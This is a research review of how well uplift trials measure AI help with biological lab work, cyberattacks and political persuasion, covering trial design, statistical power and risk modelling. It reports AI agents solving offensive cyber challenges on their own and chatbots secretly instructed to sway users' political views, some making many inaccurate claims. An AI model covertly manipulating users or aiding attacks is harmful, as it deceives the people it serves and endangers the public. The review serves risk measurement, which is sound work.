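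The number of graduates shows that many people can learn these skills, but most of them had teachers, a working laboratory and several years, so it is weaker evidence about someone learning alone. It also shows that many people already have the basic skills, and a model could help them without teaching them anything about handling equipment.

Active Site's trial is compatible with both sides of this dispute. Its 156 hours are about four full working weeks, the bottom of the range Jia and colleagues give for learning to carry out a procedure. Low completion after so little practice doesn't show what the same people could do in six months. A longer trial could help settle the dispute, because completions would keep rising if time was the main obstacle and level off if it wasn't.

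Nine of the 153 participants, or about one in 17, completed all three core tasks, and five of those nine worked without AI. So the need for hands-on skill stopped or slowed most novices. For harm at scale, the success rate without AI matters as much as the uplift from AI, though it applies only to people who have a laboratory and are willing to spend eight weeks in it.

Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, and current models don't seem to have removed it. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points in drug discovery and genomics, and asked them to choose the next step. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria. These criteria follow what the laboratory actually decided, so a sensible alternative might have scored badly.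 The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge, so an expert who could supply such a hint would get much better answers from them than a novice would.

Professional scientists have had a similar experience. A 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, covered in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, suggests why earlier tests may not have revealed this. Many of those tests use charts and images that scientists selected for publication, while everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations.

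Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. In Active Site's trial, however, AI users completed the core tasks no more often than people with only the internet. This is evidence against the claim for typical novices, but weaker evidence against it for people with more training or more time.

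SecureBio staff worked on three of the works that point towards greater risk, namely the study of computer-based tasks by Zhang and colleagues, the reanalysis, and the essay on tacit knowledge, so these are not fully independent of one another. The trial had interested backers too, including the industry's Frontier Model Forum, which helped fund it and had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

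### What the trial supplied

Active Site gave every participant a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, both of which a real actor would have to obtain. The researchers also divided the workflow into separate tasks and simplified some of them, so nobody had to complete a whole project. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that the participants could have set up a working laboratory or completed such a project without more expertise or resources.

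Outside the trial, the remaining constraints are materials, facilities, production, delivery, and screening by suppliers. CSIS concludes that progress in the life sciences still generally depends on access to materials and laboratories.

Screening also depends on governments keeping the rules up to date. In 2023 the US government issued a framework for checking certain orders, but CSIS reported in 2026 that an update due in August 2025 was still unfinished. CSIS wants the framework to cover both public and private laboratories.

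Because of these constraints, laboratory biology scales differently from cyberattacks, where another attempt can take little time or money. Each laboratory attempt uses more materials and more of someone's time, and a failure may use up supplies that are hard to replace. Giving a million people access to a model doesn't give them laboratories. A low success rate therefore limits biological attacks more than cyberattacks, although a single successful biological attack could do far more damage than most intrusions.

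The limit applies least to people who already work in laboratories, because they have facilities and practical skill. Experts can also ask a model better questions and recognise its mistakes, as Hong and colleagues point out. They might therefore gain more from good advice than novices would, though there are far fewer of them.

Active Site deliberately recruited novices, so its trial can't show how much AI helps trained people. The METR post, by one of the trial's senior authors, acknowledges that the trial directly addresses only one threat model. It says researchers should start piloting trials with experts now, because expert teams are harder to recruit and success is harder to define in new research than in an established procedure.

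## How must an uplift study be designed to say anything about scale?

In Active Site's trial, AI did not clearly help novices in a laboratory. Whether that result would hold for thousands of other people depends on choices the researchers made before the trial began, such as whom to recruit and what to count as success.

The strongest design for an uplift study is a randomized controlled trial, which randomly assigns people to work with or without AI, so any difference between the groups must come from the AI or from chance. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people with experience running uplift studies. The 16 studies discussed had a median of 110 participants, and seven dealt with worst-case misuse. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the interviews are limited evidence of how developers run their own trials.

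Published trials on dangerous tasks are rare, but cyber security now has one to compare with Active Site's. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the trial, which AISI commissioned from RAND. Participants attempted three simulated attacks, each a series of tasks covering the attack from start to finish.

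| | Biology trial | Cyber trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | 157 novices and technical users |
| Time allowed | 156 hours over eight weeks | 8 hours |
| Comparison group | Internet without AI | No AI tools |
| Models | Leading models of mid-2025 | Leading models of 2025 |
| Safeguards | Off | On |
| Whole task completed | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | Mostly no significant difference |

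### Absolute and relative uplift

Relative uplift is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. Absolute uplift is the difference between the two rates in percentage points. Rises from 1% to 2% and from 30% to 60% both double the success rate, but if 10,000 people try, the first adds 100 successes and the second adds 3,000.

The smaller rise can still matter. Suppose only 20 people try, and a single success would be a catastrophe. Raising each person's chance of success from 1% to 2% raises the chance of at least one success from 18% to 33%. Raising it from 30% to 60% makes little difference, because at least one success was already almost certain. The number of extra successes matters most for common crimes, but when the harm is a rare catastrophe, doubling a very low success rate can matter more than doubling a high one.

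On the easiest attack in the cyber trial, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical users. An 18-point gain could be a tenfold increase, from 2% to 20%, or a rise of less than a third, from 60% to 78%. Researchers therefore need to publish the success rates both with and without AI. Neither the percentage-point gain nor the relative increase necessarily holds for other groups. For example, a doubling found among novices can't apply to experts who already succeed 60% of the time.

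### The people who stand in for attackers

Researchers can't recruit the people they are worried about, so students and professionals stand in for criminals and terrorists. If the volunteers are more skilled than the actor in the threat model, they succeed too often without AI, which leaves less room for AI to improve their results. If they aren't skilled enough, nobody in either group finishes and the trial shows no uplift. The cyber trial had this problem with its harder attacks, which almost nobody completed with or without AI.

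Volunteers also have less reason to persist than someone with a grudge or the prospect of a ransom. Active Site paid people by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. *Beyond Automation* (2026), a study of penetration testing (authorised hacking to find weaknesses), paid each of its 40 participants a flat 1,000 yuan. Low motivation makes success rates too low in both groups, but it could bias the uplift estimate in either direction. A determined attacker would work harder to get useful answers out of a model, so a trial with volunteers may understate uplift. But Aguirre and colleagues found that AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack, and they suggest that part of the benefit was the motivation to carry on, which an already motivated attacker wouldn't gain.

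Paying volunteers for success would make them behave more like attackers, but it would also give the comparison group a reason to cheat, as Paskov and colleagues point out.

### What the comparison group may use

Uplift looks smaller than it is when people in the comparison group secretly use AI. Suppose 20% of people succeed without AI and 40% succeed with it. If a fifth of the comparison group secretly use AI and benefit as much as the AI group, the comparison group's success rate rises to 24%, and the measured uplift falls from 20 percentage points to 16.

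Active Site blocked AI tools on the devices it supplied and on the network, including the AI summaries in search engines. In the exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted they had occasionally used AI, and Hong and colleagues found that excluding them changed none of the conclusions. A ban on AI would be much harder to enforce in a trial where people work at home on their own computers.

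As AI becomes part of ordinary software, a comparison group without it becomes less realistic. If attackers already use last year's model, comparing a new model with no AI overstates what releasing the new one would add. Giving the comparison group last year's model fixes this, but it creates what one interviewee called a "boiling frog" problem. If each of five releases makes success 1.3 times as likely as the one before, each trial would show a modest effect even though success becomes 3.7 times as likely overall. A trial with three groups (no AI, the existing model and the new one) could measure both the new model's added effect and the total effect of AI, but it would need 50% more people.

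Participants also know which group they are in, so people without AI may feel disadvantaged and give up, which would exaggerate uplift. In the biology trial, the internet group became more convinced over time that AI would have helped them, while the AI group's belief that it was helping declined. But both groups reported similar effort and frustration throughout, so discouragement probably didn't distort the result much.

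### Which model, and with which safeguards

An AI model can change during a trial, which Paskov and colleagues regard as the problem most specific to AI. One interviewee noticed that a model had started refusing more requests although its name had not changed, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. If nobody notices such a change, the model looks less helpful than it was. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* that researchers use the same model version for the whole study.

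Active Site added new models as companies released them. GPT-5 arrived on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Everyone in the AI group got them at the same time, so the comparison stayed fair, but the result reflects a changing mix of models, mostly older than GPT-5.

Safeguards strongly affect what a trial measures. In the cyber trial, half of the AI users had requests refused, and 40% of those people (about a fifth of all AI users) needed three or more follow-ups. Leaving safeguards on understates what someone could do with a downloadable model or a way around the restrictions, while switching them off, as Active Site did, overstates what an ordinary customer can do. To estimate harm at scale, researchers need results both with and without safeguards, because most people have the restricted version but the few most dangerous people may have an unrestricted one.

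The cyber trial was out of date before RAND published it in May 2026. Four weeks later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that Claude Code, a program that lets a model carry out tasks on a computer, had solved all the same challenges using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. Each challenge took under an hour, and together they cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

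This follow-up did not randomly assign novices to use the agent, so it was not a second trial. It also changed both the models and the software around them, so we can't tell which made the difference. But once a model can do a whole task by itself, a trial of how well people use it for that task has little left to measure. The main barrier is then getting the agent running, and Sperisen and colleagues expect that barrier to fall quickly.

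Agents working alone still fail against other targets. *Beyond Automation* paired participants by experience and randomly gave one member of each pair Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a cheap Chinese model. The study also ran the same system without a person, on the same network and with the same budget, and the system failed to break into any internal machine. Adding such a run to a trial costs little and shows early whether the person is still needed.

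Laboratory trials will stay relevant for longer, because somebody still has to do the physical work, but they too are slow. Companies released four leading models during Active Site's trial, and they typically release a model only days or weeks after finishing it. One of the trial's senior authors has proposed running large trials about twice a year to check whether quicker tests predict real effects. This would work where a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, but not for downloadable models, which nobody can recall.

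According to the same author, a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial took four people more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, while two leading biology benchmarks cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Giving existing participants another model adds little to the cost, but if everyone can use every model, the trial can't show which one helped. Testing each model with a separate group would require many more participants. The author also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good ones take months to develop.

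### Training and time

People who don't know how to use AI well get less out of it. One practitioner interviewed expected little uplift for a complete beginner, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use AI. A trial with untrained users can therefore measure their current uplift accurately but underestimate what they would get from AI a year later. Training participants risks overestimating uplift for typical novices. Some participants in the computer-based biology study by Zhang and colleagues already had experience evaluating models or writing prompts, so their results may overstate what a typical novice would achieve.

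Active Site gave all participants four hours of AI training before assigning them to groups. Training only the AI group would have mixed the effect of the training with the effect of the models. Four hours may still have been too few for people to get the best out of the models. Kelly and colleagues recommend measuring participants' skill with AI beforehand and balancing the groups on it. Showing that AI helps skilled users more than unskilled ones takes about four times as many participants as showing that it helps on average.

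The time limit can determine whether a study finds uplift. If everyone finishes a task in 12 weeks without AI and in 6 weeks with it, an 8-week trial would find that AI raises success from 0% to 100%, while a 16-week trial would find no effect on success. If everyone needed 20 weeks without AI and 10 with it, the 8-week trial would also find no effect. Researchers should therefore record when people finish as well as whether they do, and choose a limit that suits the threat model. Eight hours may be realistic for an opportunistic intruder, but it is far too short for a group willing to spend months.

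Comparing only the people who finish can also mislead. In the cyber trial, novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical users 1.4 times faster, though neither difference was statistically significant. If AI helps slower people finish when they would otherwise have given up, their times lower the AI group's average speed, and the comparison understates the benefit.

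### What to count as success

An interviewee working on a cyber trial worried that its simulated systems might not resemble real ones: "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" Tasks that are too tidy often favour the group with AI. Researchers also have to restrict participants to one or a few paths to harm, and finding no uplift on one path doesn't rule it out on the others.

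Completing the whole path is the most relevant outcome, but it may be so rare that researchers learn almost nothing from it in a trial. Intermediate outcomes, such as reaching a certain step, are more common and easier to compare. Suppose AI raises the share of people who get past the first step from 40% to 60%, and one in ten of them then finishes. Overall success rises from 4% to 6%. A trial would need about 75 people per group to detect the difference at the first step and nearly 1,500 per group to detect it at the end.

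The easier measurement is useful only if progress at the first step leads to more completed attacks. The bottleneck may be a later step, and if the extra people whom AI gets started all fail there, the success rate stays at 4% and the early result is a false alarm. The cyber trial found most of its uplift at the beginning of the attacks, which suggests that AI can bring in new attackers but is weak evidence that they would finish.

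Active Site chose a milestone for each task in advance, and the AI group did better on all but one. But most of these milestones came late in the tasks, so they missed much of the early progress. The researchers later divided the tasks into smaller steps, which captured more of this progress but also gave them more freedom to decide what to count. Intermediate outcomes are most convincing when researchers choose them beforehand and report them alongside the final result.

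### How many people a trial needs

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Suppose 6.6% of people succeed without AI, as in the biology trial, and AI doubles that to 13.2%. A one-sided 5% test looks only for an improvement and has a 5% chance of finding one when AI does nothing. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

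where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI, 1.645 comes from the 5% test and 0.842 from the wish for 80% power. Putting in 0.066 and 0.132 gives 250 people per group, or 500 in all. Fisher's exact test, the more cautious method that Active Site used, would need about 280 per group.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1,820 |
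| 6.6% | 13.2% | 250 |
| 18.8% | 37.6% | 68 |
| 30% | 60% | 31 |

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, for which about 75 people per group would have given 90% power. The tasks turned out to be much harder, and the actual baseline success rate was 6.6%. At that baseline, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate to about 12.4%.

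Many other studies are probably also too small to reliably detect anything but a large effect. The median study in the interviews had 110 participants. With that sample size and a baseline success rate of 6.6%, a trial would have 80% power only if AI raised the success rate to about 23%.

"No significant difference" means that the trial couldn't distinguish the effect from zero, not that the effect is zero. In the biology trial, the 95% interval for absolute uplift runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points. If 10,000 similar people had similar laboratories, AI could have led to anywhere from about 1,000 fewer successes to about 700 more.

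To show that AI adds little, researchers must decide in advance the largest increase in success they could accept, then check that the data rule out anything larger. If AI has no effect and the baseline success rate is 6.6%, ruling out a doubling takes about 175 people per group. Ruling out a rise of two percentage points takes about 1,900 per group. Even a two-point rise would mean 200 more successes among 10,000 people. For threats that many people could attempt, no affordable trial can rule out every increase that would matter.

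### Fixing the analysis in advance

A researcher who checks five unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. Choosing the main outcome after seeing the data therefore tends to exaggerate uplift, or to hide it if the researcher prefers a reassuring answer.

The biology trial shows how the choice of analysis can affect a result. On the core task that relied most on manual technique, the AI group's lead fell just short of significance when the researchers counted everyone (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without it, a significant difference (p = 0.025). Counting everyone is usually safer, because AI may affect who drops out. Active Site registered its main outcome before the trial started and its full analysis plan before anyone learned who had been in which group.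 It lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial ended, but before the groups were revealed.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, noted that the field had no design or reporting standards for uplift studies and suggested borrowing them from medicine and social science. Kelly and colleagues have since written 33 guidelines. They ask researchers to register the plan publicly, name one main outcome, track who actually used AI and publish the data. They also provide a template for stating results, which for the biology trial would read roughly: over eight weeks, among people with at most two weeks' laboratory experience, access to mid-2025 models changed completion of three core tasks by −1.4 percentage points (95% interval −10 to +7) compared with internet access alone. Any claim about other people, models or periods needs further evidence.

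Kelly and colleagues' guideline that new claims of an AI effect should meet a threshold of p < 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, could do harm if companies applied it carelessly. A two-sided test at that level would need about 540 people per group to detect the doubling from 6.6%. In a trial the size of Active Site's, the test would have less than a one-in-ten chance of detecting that doubling. The strict threshold protects against false claims that AI helps, but for dangerous abilities, missing a real effect may be the worse mistake. A company could run a small trial, apply the strict threshold and report no significant uplift almost regardless of the true effect.

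The guidelines partly guard against this by requiring a sample size calculation and by treating p-values as degrees of evidence instead of a pass mark. The Los Alamos pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, goes further and argues that such research can't rely on traditional significance tests and must also draw on observations of what participants did. The reanalysis of Active Site's trial by Rodriguez and colleagues supports that view, because it used chat transcripts to find wrong advice from the models that a count of successes could not have revealed. Nobody has yet tested whether following the 33 guidelines leads to better studies.

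### What a trial of individuals cannot measure

Researchers decide how many people take part in a trial, so they can't learn from it how many would attempt a real attack. If AI doubles each person's chance of success and triples the number of people who try, successes rise sixfold, but the trial measures only the doubling.

Trials also prevent participants from helping one another. Active Site blocked email and messaging and didn't let participants post on forums, because shared advice would have blurred the difference between the groups. Outside a trial, one person who succeeds can pass the method on to everyone else. A success rate measured on isolated individuals may understate how often people would succeed in a community that shares what it learns.

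Teams are harder still to study, since a trial of 250 teams per group might need well over a thousand people. The NeuroGrid hacking contest came near that scale, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. Over 72 hours, 120 teams with AI agents and 958 human-only teams attempted at least one of its 36 challenges, and the AI teams completed significantly more of them. But the article describes no random assignment. If stronger or keener teams were more likely to enter with AI, the results overstate the benefit of AI.

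A short trial can also badly misestimate both relative and absolute uplift for an actor who has years to keep trying. Suppose a person has a 5% chance of success in eight weeks without AI and a 10% chance with it. If those chances stayed the same over the 13 eight-week periods in two years, the person would have a 49% chance of succeeding at least once without AI and a 75% chance with it. Relative uplift would fall from a factor of 2 to about 1.5, while absolute uplift would grow from 5 percentage points to 26. Real people learn from failure or give up, so the true figures would differ.

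One practitioner suggested using the staggered releases that companies often do anyway. If a model reaches some places or customers earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their behaviour, researchers can compare what happens in each group. This would capture some of the newcomers, sharing and teamwork that a trial excludes. It could work for frequent and visible harms such as online fraud, but serious biological attacks are so rare that the comparison would almost certainly find none in either group.

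## Does persuasion in an experiment predict influence over a population?

Volunteers represent attackers in trials of cyberattacks and laboratory work, but targets in persuasion experiments. Because these targets are ordinary members of the public, researchers can recruit tens of thousands of volunteers online.

Persuasion experiments need many participants because the effect on each person is small. Someone who changes their mind after talking to a chatbot might have changed it anyway, so a single success is even weaker evidence in a persuasion experiment than on a cyber range. One changed vote also does little harm unless many others change too.

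Repeating a persuasive conversation with another person costs a few cents. The bottleneck is getting people to pay attention to it.

### What one conversation does

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants talked with one of 19 models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

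The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved it by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. About 30% of that combination's claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. Tailoring arguments to the individual, a common worry about AI persuasion, added less than one point. Extra training had a larger effect, and it made a small downloadable model about as persuasive as GPT-4o, a leading model at the time.

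Voters' opinions of presidential candidates are harder to shift. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., Nature, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. According to Science in Poland, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. These shifts were about four times the effect of advertising in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

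Smithsonian Magazine reports that similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland moved candidate ratings by about ten points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes another experiment that also produced a double-digit shift, this time on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. People may be easier to persuade about questions they have barely thought about.

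Part of the persuasive effect lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of it remained a month after conversations with GPT-4o, and Vargiu and Nai put the figure for Lin and colleagues' experiment at about a third. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay lower, in-state college fees. Support rose by about 13 percentage points immediately and was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. A three-minute video of a teacher making the same case worked equally well.

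Chen and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in that experiment and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a second one, where the chatbot was no more persuasive than real campaign ads. However, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that newer models outperformed campaign ads.

### From one conversation to many voters

The number of people a campaign changes depends on five quantities:

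people changed = people reached × share who engage × share of those who change their minds × share of changes that last × share that survive counter-messaging

In an example with invented numbers, a campaign invites 10 million people to talk to its chatbot, and 1% accept. Of those 100,000 people, 10% switch to the campaign's side. By election day, 6,000 of these 10,000 people have drifted back, and rival campaigns have won back half of the other 4,000. The campaign gains 2,000 votes, or one for every 5,000 people it invited. If all 2,000 people would otherwise have voted for the opponent, the margin moves by 4,000 votes.

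A more persuasive chatbot would raise the total only modestly. The best combination in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments was 1.7 times as persuasive as the average one, which would bring the total to about 3,400 votes. If 20% of people accepted the invitation instead of 1%, the total would be 40,000. A 2025 essay, *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, makes the same argument about digital content in general. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

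The effect sizes from most experiments can't be used directly in this formula. An average shift of ten points on a 0–100 scale could mean that one person in ten reversed their view completely, or that everyone moved slightly and nobody changed their vote. Opinions in a survey also differ from behaviour, though *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI can influence behaviour too.

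### The price of attention

Chen and colleagues compared the cost of three ways to recruit people to talk to their chatbot. Ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat cost $3.68 per conversation, and ads offering $1 for a conversation cost $2.64. They estimated that recruiting through Prolific, a paid survey panel, would cost $2.39. Running the model accounted for only about five cents of the $3.68.

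To estimate the cost per persuaded voter, they assumed that each conversation had a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, as in their survey experiment. For ordinary campaigning, they used YouTube ads at $50 per thousand views. They assumed that these ads would have only 1% of their experimental effect outside the experiment, where people don't have to watch and pay attention. This was the lowest estimate among the 12 experts they consulted, and the median was 14%. The table shows how much the comparison depends on the 1% assumption.

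| Cost per persuaded voter | Ads keep 1% of their effect, chats 100% (as in the paper) | Ads keep 14%, chats 100% | Both keep 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ads | $100 | $7 | $7 |
| Chatbot, Meta ads without payment | $74 | $74 | $526 |
| Chatbot, Meta ads with $1 payment | $53 | $53 | $377 |
| Chatbot, survey panel | $48 | $48 | $341 |

The chatbot looks cheaper only in the paper's own scenario. If ads keep more than about 2% of their experimental effect, they are cheaper than all three chatbot methods. The last column may underrate chatbots, since someone who chooses to talk to one is probably paying more attention than someone waiting for an ad to finish. But Chen and colleagues noticed that people who arrived through Meta ads engaged less than survey participants did, so 100% is probably too high for chatbots.

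The chatbot methods could also reach only a limited number of people. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for 5,500 extra votes. In the test, fewer than 1% of people who saw the paid Meta ad had a conversation of at least two messages. At the same response rate, showing the ad to 130 million adults would produce about 57,000 votes. A month of YouTube ads could reach 42 million people, which would produce 21,000 votes under the paper's assumption or nearly 300,000 under the experts' median estimate.

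Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that this spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 total, which was therefore about $62,000 at most. Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, reports that by October the Wesleyan Media Project had counted 220 ads made at least partly with AI and $137 million in spending, an average of over $600,000 per ad.

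These figures measure how much campaigns spent to show the ads, not how many people the ads persuaded. A campaign that would otherwise have run a human-made ad in the same slot gains only if the AI version is cheaper or more persuasive. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of the AI videos carried no disclosure. That is an honesty problem, but it doesn't show that the ads worked better. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the chatbot was about equally persuasive whether it claimed to be a human or an AI.

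### Eight weeks of ordinary use

A company that runs a popular chatbot wouldn't need to buy attention, because people already talk to its chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what such a company could achieve by secretly changing the chatbot's instructions. They built a chatbot with the features of popular commercial ones and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email.

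After participants had used the chatbot for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot argued against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic fit naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely opinions vary between people, and in percentage points of support.

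| | Hidden persuasion for eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Shift in support | 1 point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7) | 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Typical length of the argument | 54 words | 212 words |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the hidden persuasion. Limited exposure explains part of the difference, since 40% of people in the hidden-persuasion group never had a conversation in which basic income came up. Adjusting for people who received no argument roughly doubles the estimated effect of hidden persuasion, to 0.068 standard deviations, which is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

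The hidden arguments were much shorter, which probably explains some of the remaining gap, and timing may explain more. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but many of the hidden arguments were days or weeks old by the final survey. If the open conversation's effect faded to 40% of its initial size after a month, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, it would be about four times as large as the effect of hidden persuasion, instead of ten. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening within a day of the survey, hidden persuasion had an effect of 0.099, about three times the overall figure. Velez and colleagues caution against reading that comparison as causal, because it groups people by what they did during the trial.

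More exposure did not clearly make the chatbot more persuasive. The researchers used earlier conversations to predict which people would give the chatbot the most opportunities to persuade them. The top third went on to have more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further. Increasing the number of brief mentions may therefore change fewer people's opinions than the formula implies.

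Ordinary users would probably encounter even fewer arguments than these participants did. The researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks only a third of the hidden-persuasion group had encountered the topic, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page. But a determined company could train its model specifically to persuade, or have it argue more forcefully.

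Arguing more forcefully would also make the attempt easier to notice. Even with the restrained version, users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. But during the trial they used it just as much and trusted it just as much. Since the researchers were paying them to use it, the trial can't show how many would have left without payment.

### Does a huge audience remove the limit?

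Hackenburg and colleagues describe attention as a "critical bottleneck" because they doubt that many people outside a survey would choose to have long political discussions with a chatbot. In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Simon also thinks AI is unlikely to have much effect on election results soon, and worries more about a slow loss of trust in institutions.

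The opposing view is that nobody has to persuade people to start a conversation with AI, because more than a billion already use it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) notes that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week, sometimes about politics, and that campaigns reportedly already use AI to text with voters. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reports that some voters also ask chatbots to research their ballots or even choose a candidate.

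Political conversations make up a small share of Claude's use in the US. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that politics accounted for about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in April and May 2026, and that only 3% of those ended in advice or a recommendation. Politics' share of conversations rose by about a fifth in states holding primary elections. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that, in late September, elections or voting came up in 0.51% of US conversations and users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%.

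Even small percentages could amount to many conversations. If a billion people each had ten conversations a week, and these September percentages applied to all of them, roughly 51 million conversations a week would be about elections, including a million requests for a voting recommendation. Velez and colleagues expect people who raise politics with a chatbot to be unusually engaged and hard to persuade. But someone who asks about an obscure ballot measure may not have made up their mind, and relatively few votes can decide such a contest.

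The threat is therefore limited by attention to a degree that depends on who is trying to persuade. An outside group has to pay for nearly every conversation, as Chen and colleagues did, and access to a better model barely changes that. A company with a popular chatbot, or anyone who gained control of the chatbot's instructions, would already have an audience.

For that company, even a small effect could matter. If 100 million voters used its chatbot and hidden persuasion moved support by one percentage point, a million people would change sides. For the same number of voters, the 95% interval from the field experiment runs from 1.6 million people moving away from the intended side to 3.7 million moving toward it. Reliably detecting a one-point change in support would take about 29,000 participants, more than ten times as many as completed the final survey. Velez and colleagues suggest auditing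 the chatbots by regularly giving them the same prompts and checking whether the answers have become more political. Such an audit could expose an attempt at mass persuasion even if the effect on each person were too small for a trial to detect.

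## How can test results be turned into an estimate of harm?

A persuasion campaign's effect is the number of people it reaches multiplied by a series of shares. A similar multiplication gives the harm from other kinds of misuse:

expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, and outside experts built a method around this formula. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

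Suppose 1,000 criminals each make ten attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success does $100,000 of damage. That gives 200 successes and $20 million of harm. If AI brings in 20% more criminals, lets each make 50% more attempts, raises the success rate to 3% and increases the damage per success by 10%, the total becomes about $59 million. Together, these four moderate-looking changes nearly triple the harm. A capability evaluation provides some evidence about the success rate, but very little about the number of criminals, how many attempts each makes or the damage per success.

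Even a test's success rate can't go straight into the formula. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 runs, but it started inside a network that nobody was defending. If a criminal had a 10% chance of getting into such a network and then a 50% chance of going unnoticed, the overall chance of success would be 3% (10% × 50% × 60%).

### Six steps from a benchmark to a dollar figure

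The method has six steps.

1. Choose the scenarios. Each combines an actor, a target and a type of attack. Murray and colleagues counted 560 possible combinations for cyberattacks and modelled nine, favouring those that were common in the past, realistic and likely to be affected by AI.
2. Build a model of each scenario from the four factors. The chance of success is split further into the steps of an attack, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics.
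3. Estimate the baseline value of every factor, with no useful help from AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI ability. The cyber study used two benchmarks: Cybench, with 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, with 40 real software flaws.
5. Estimate how each factor changes as AI solves harder benchmark tasks.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

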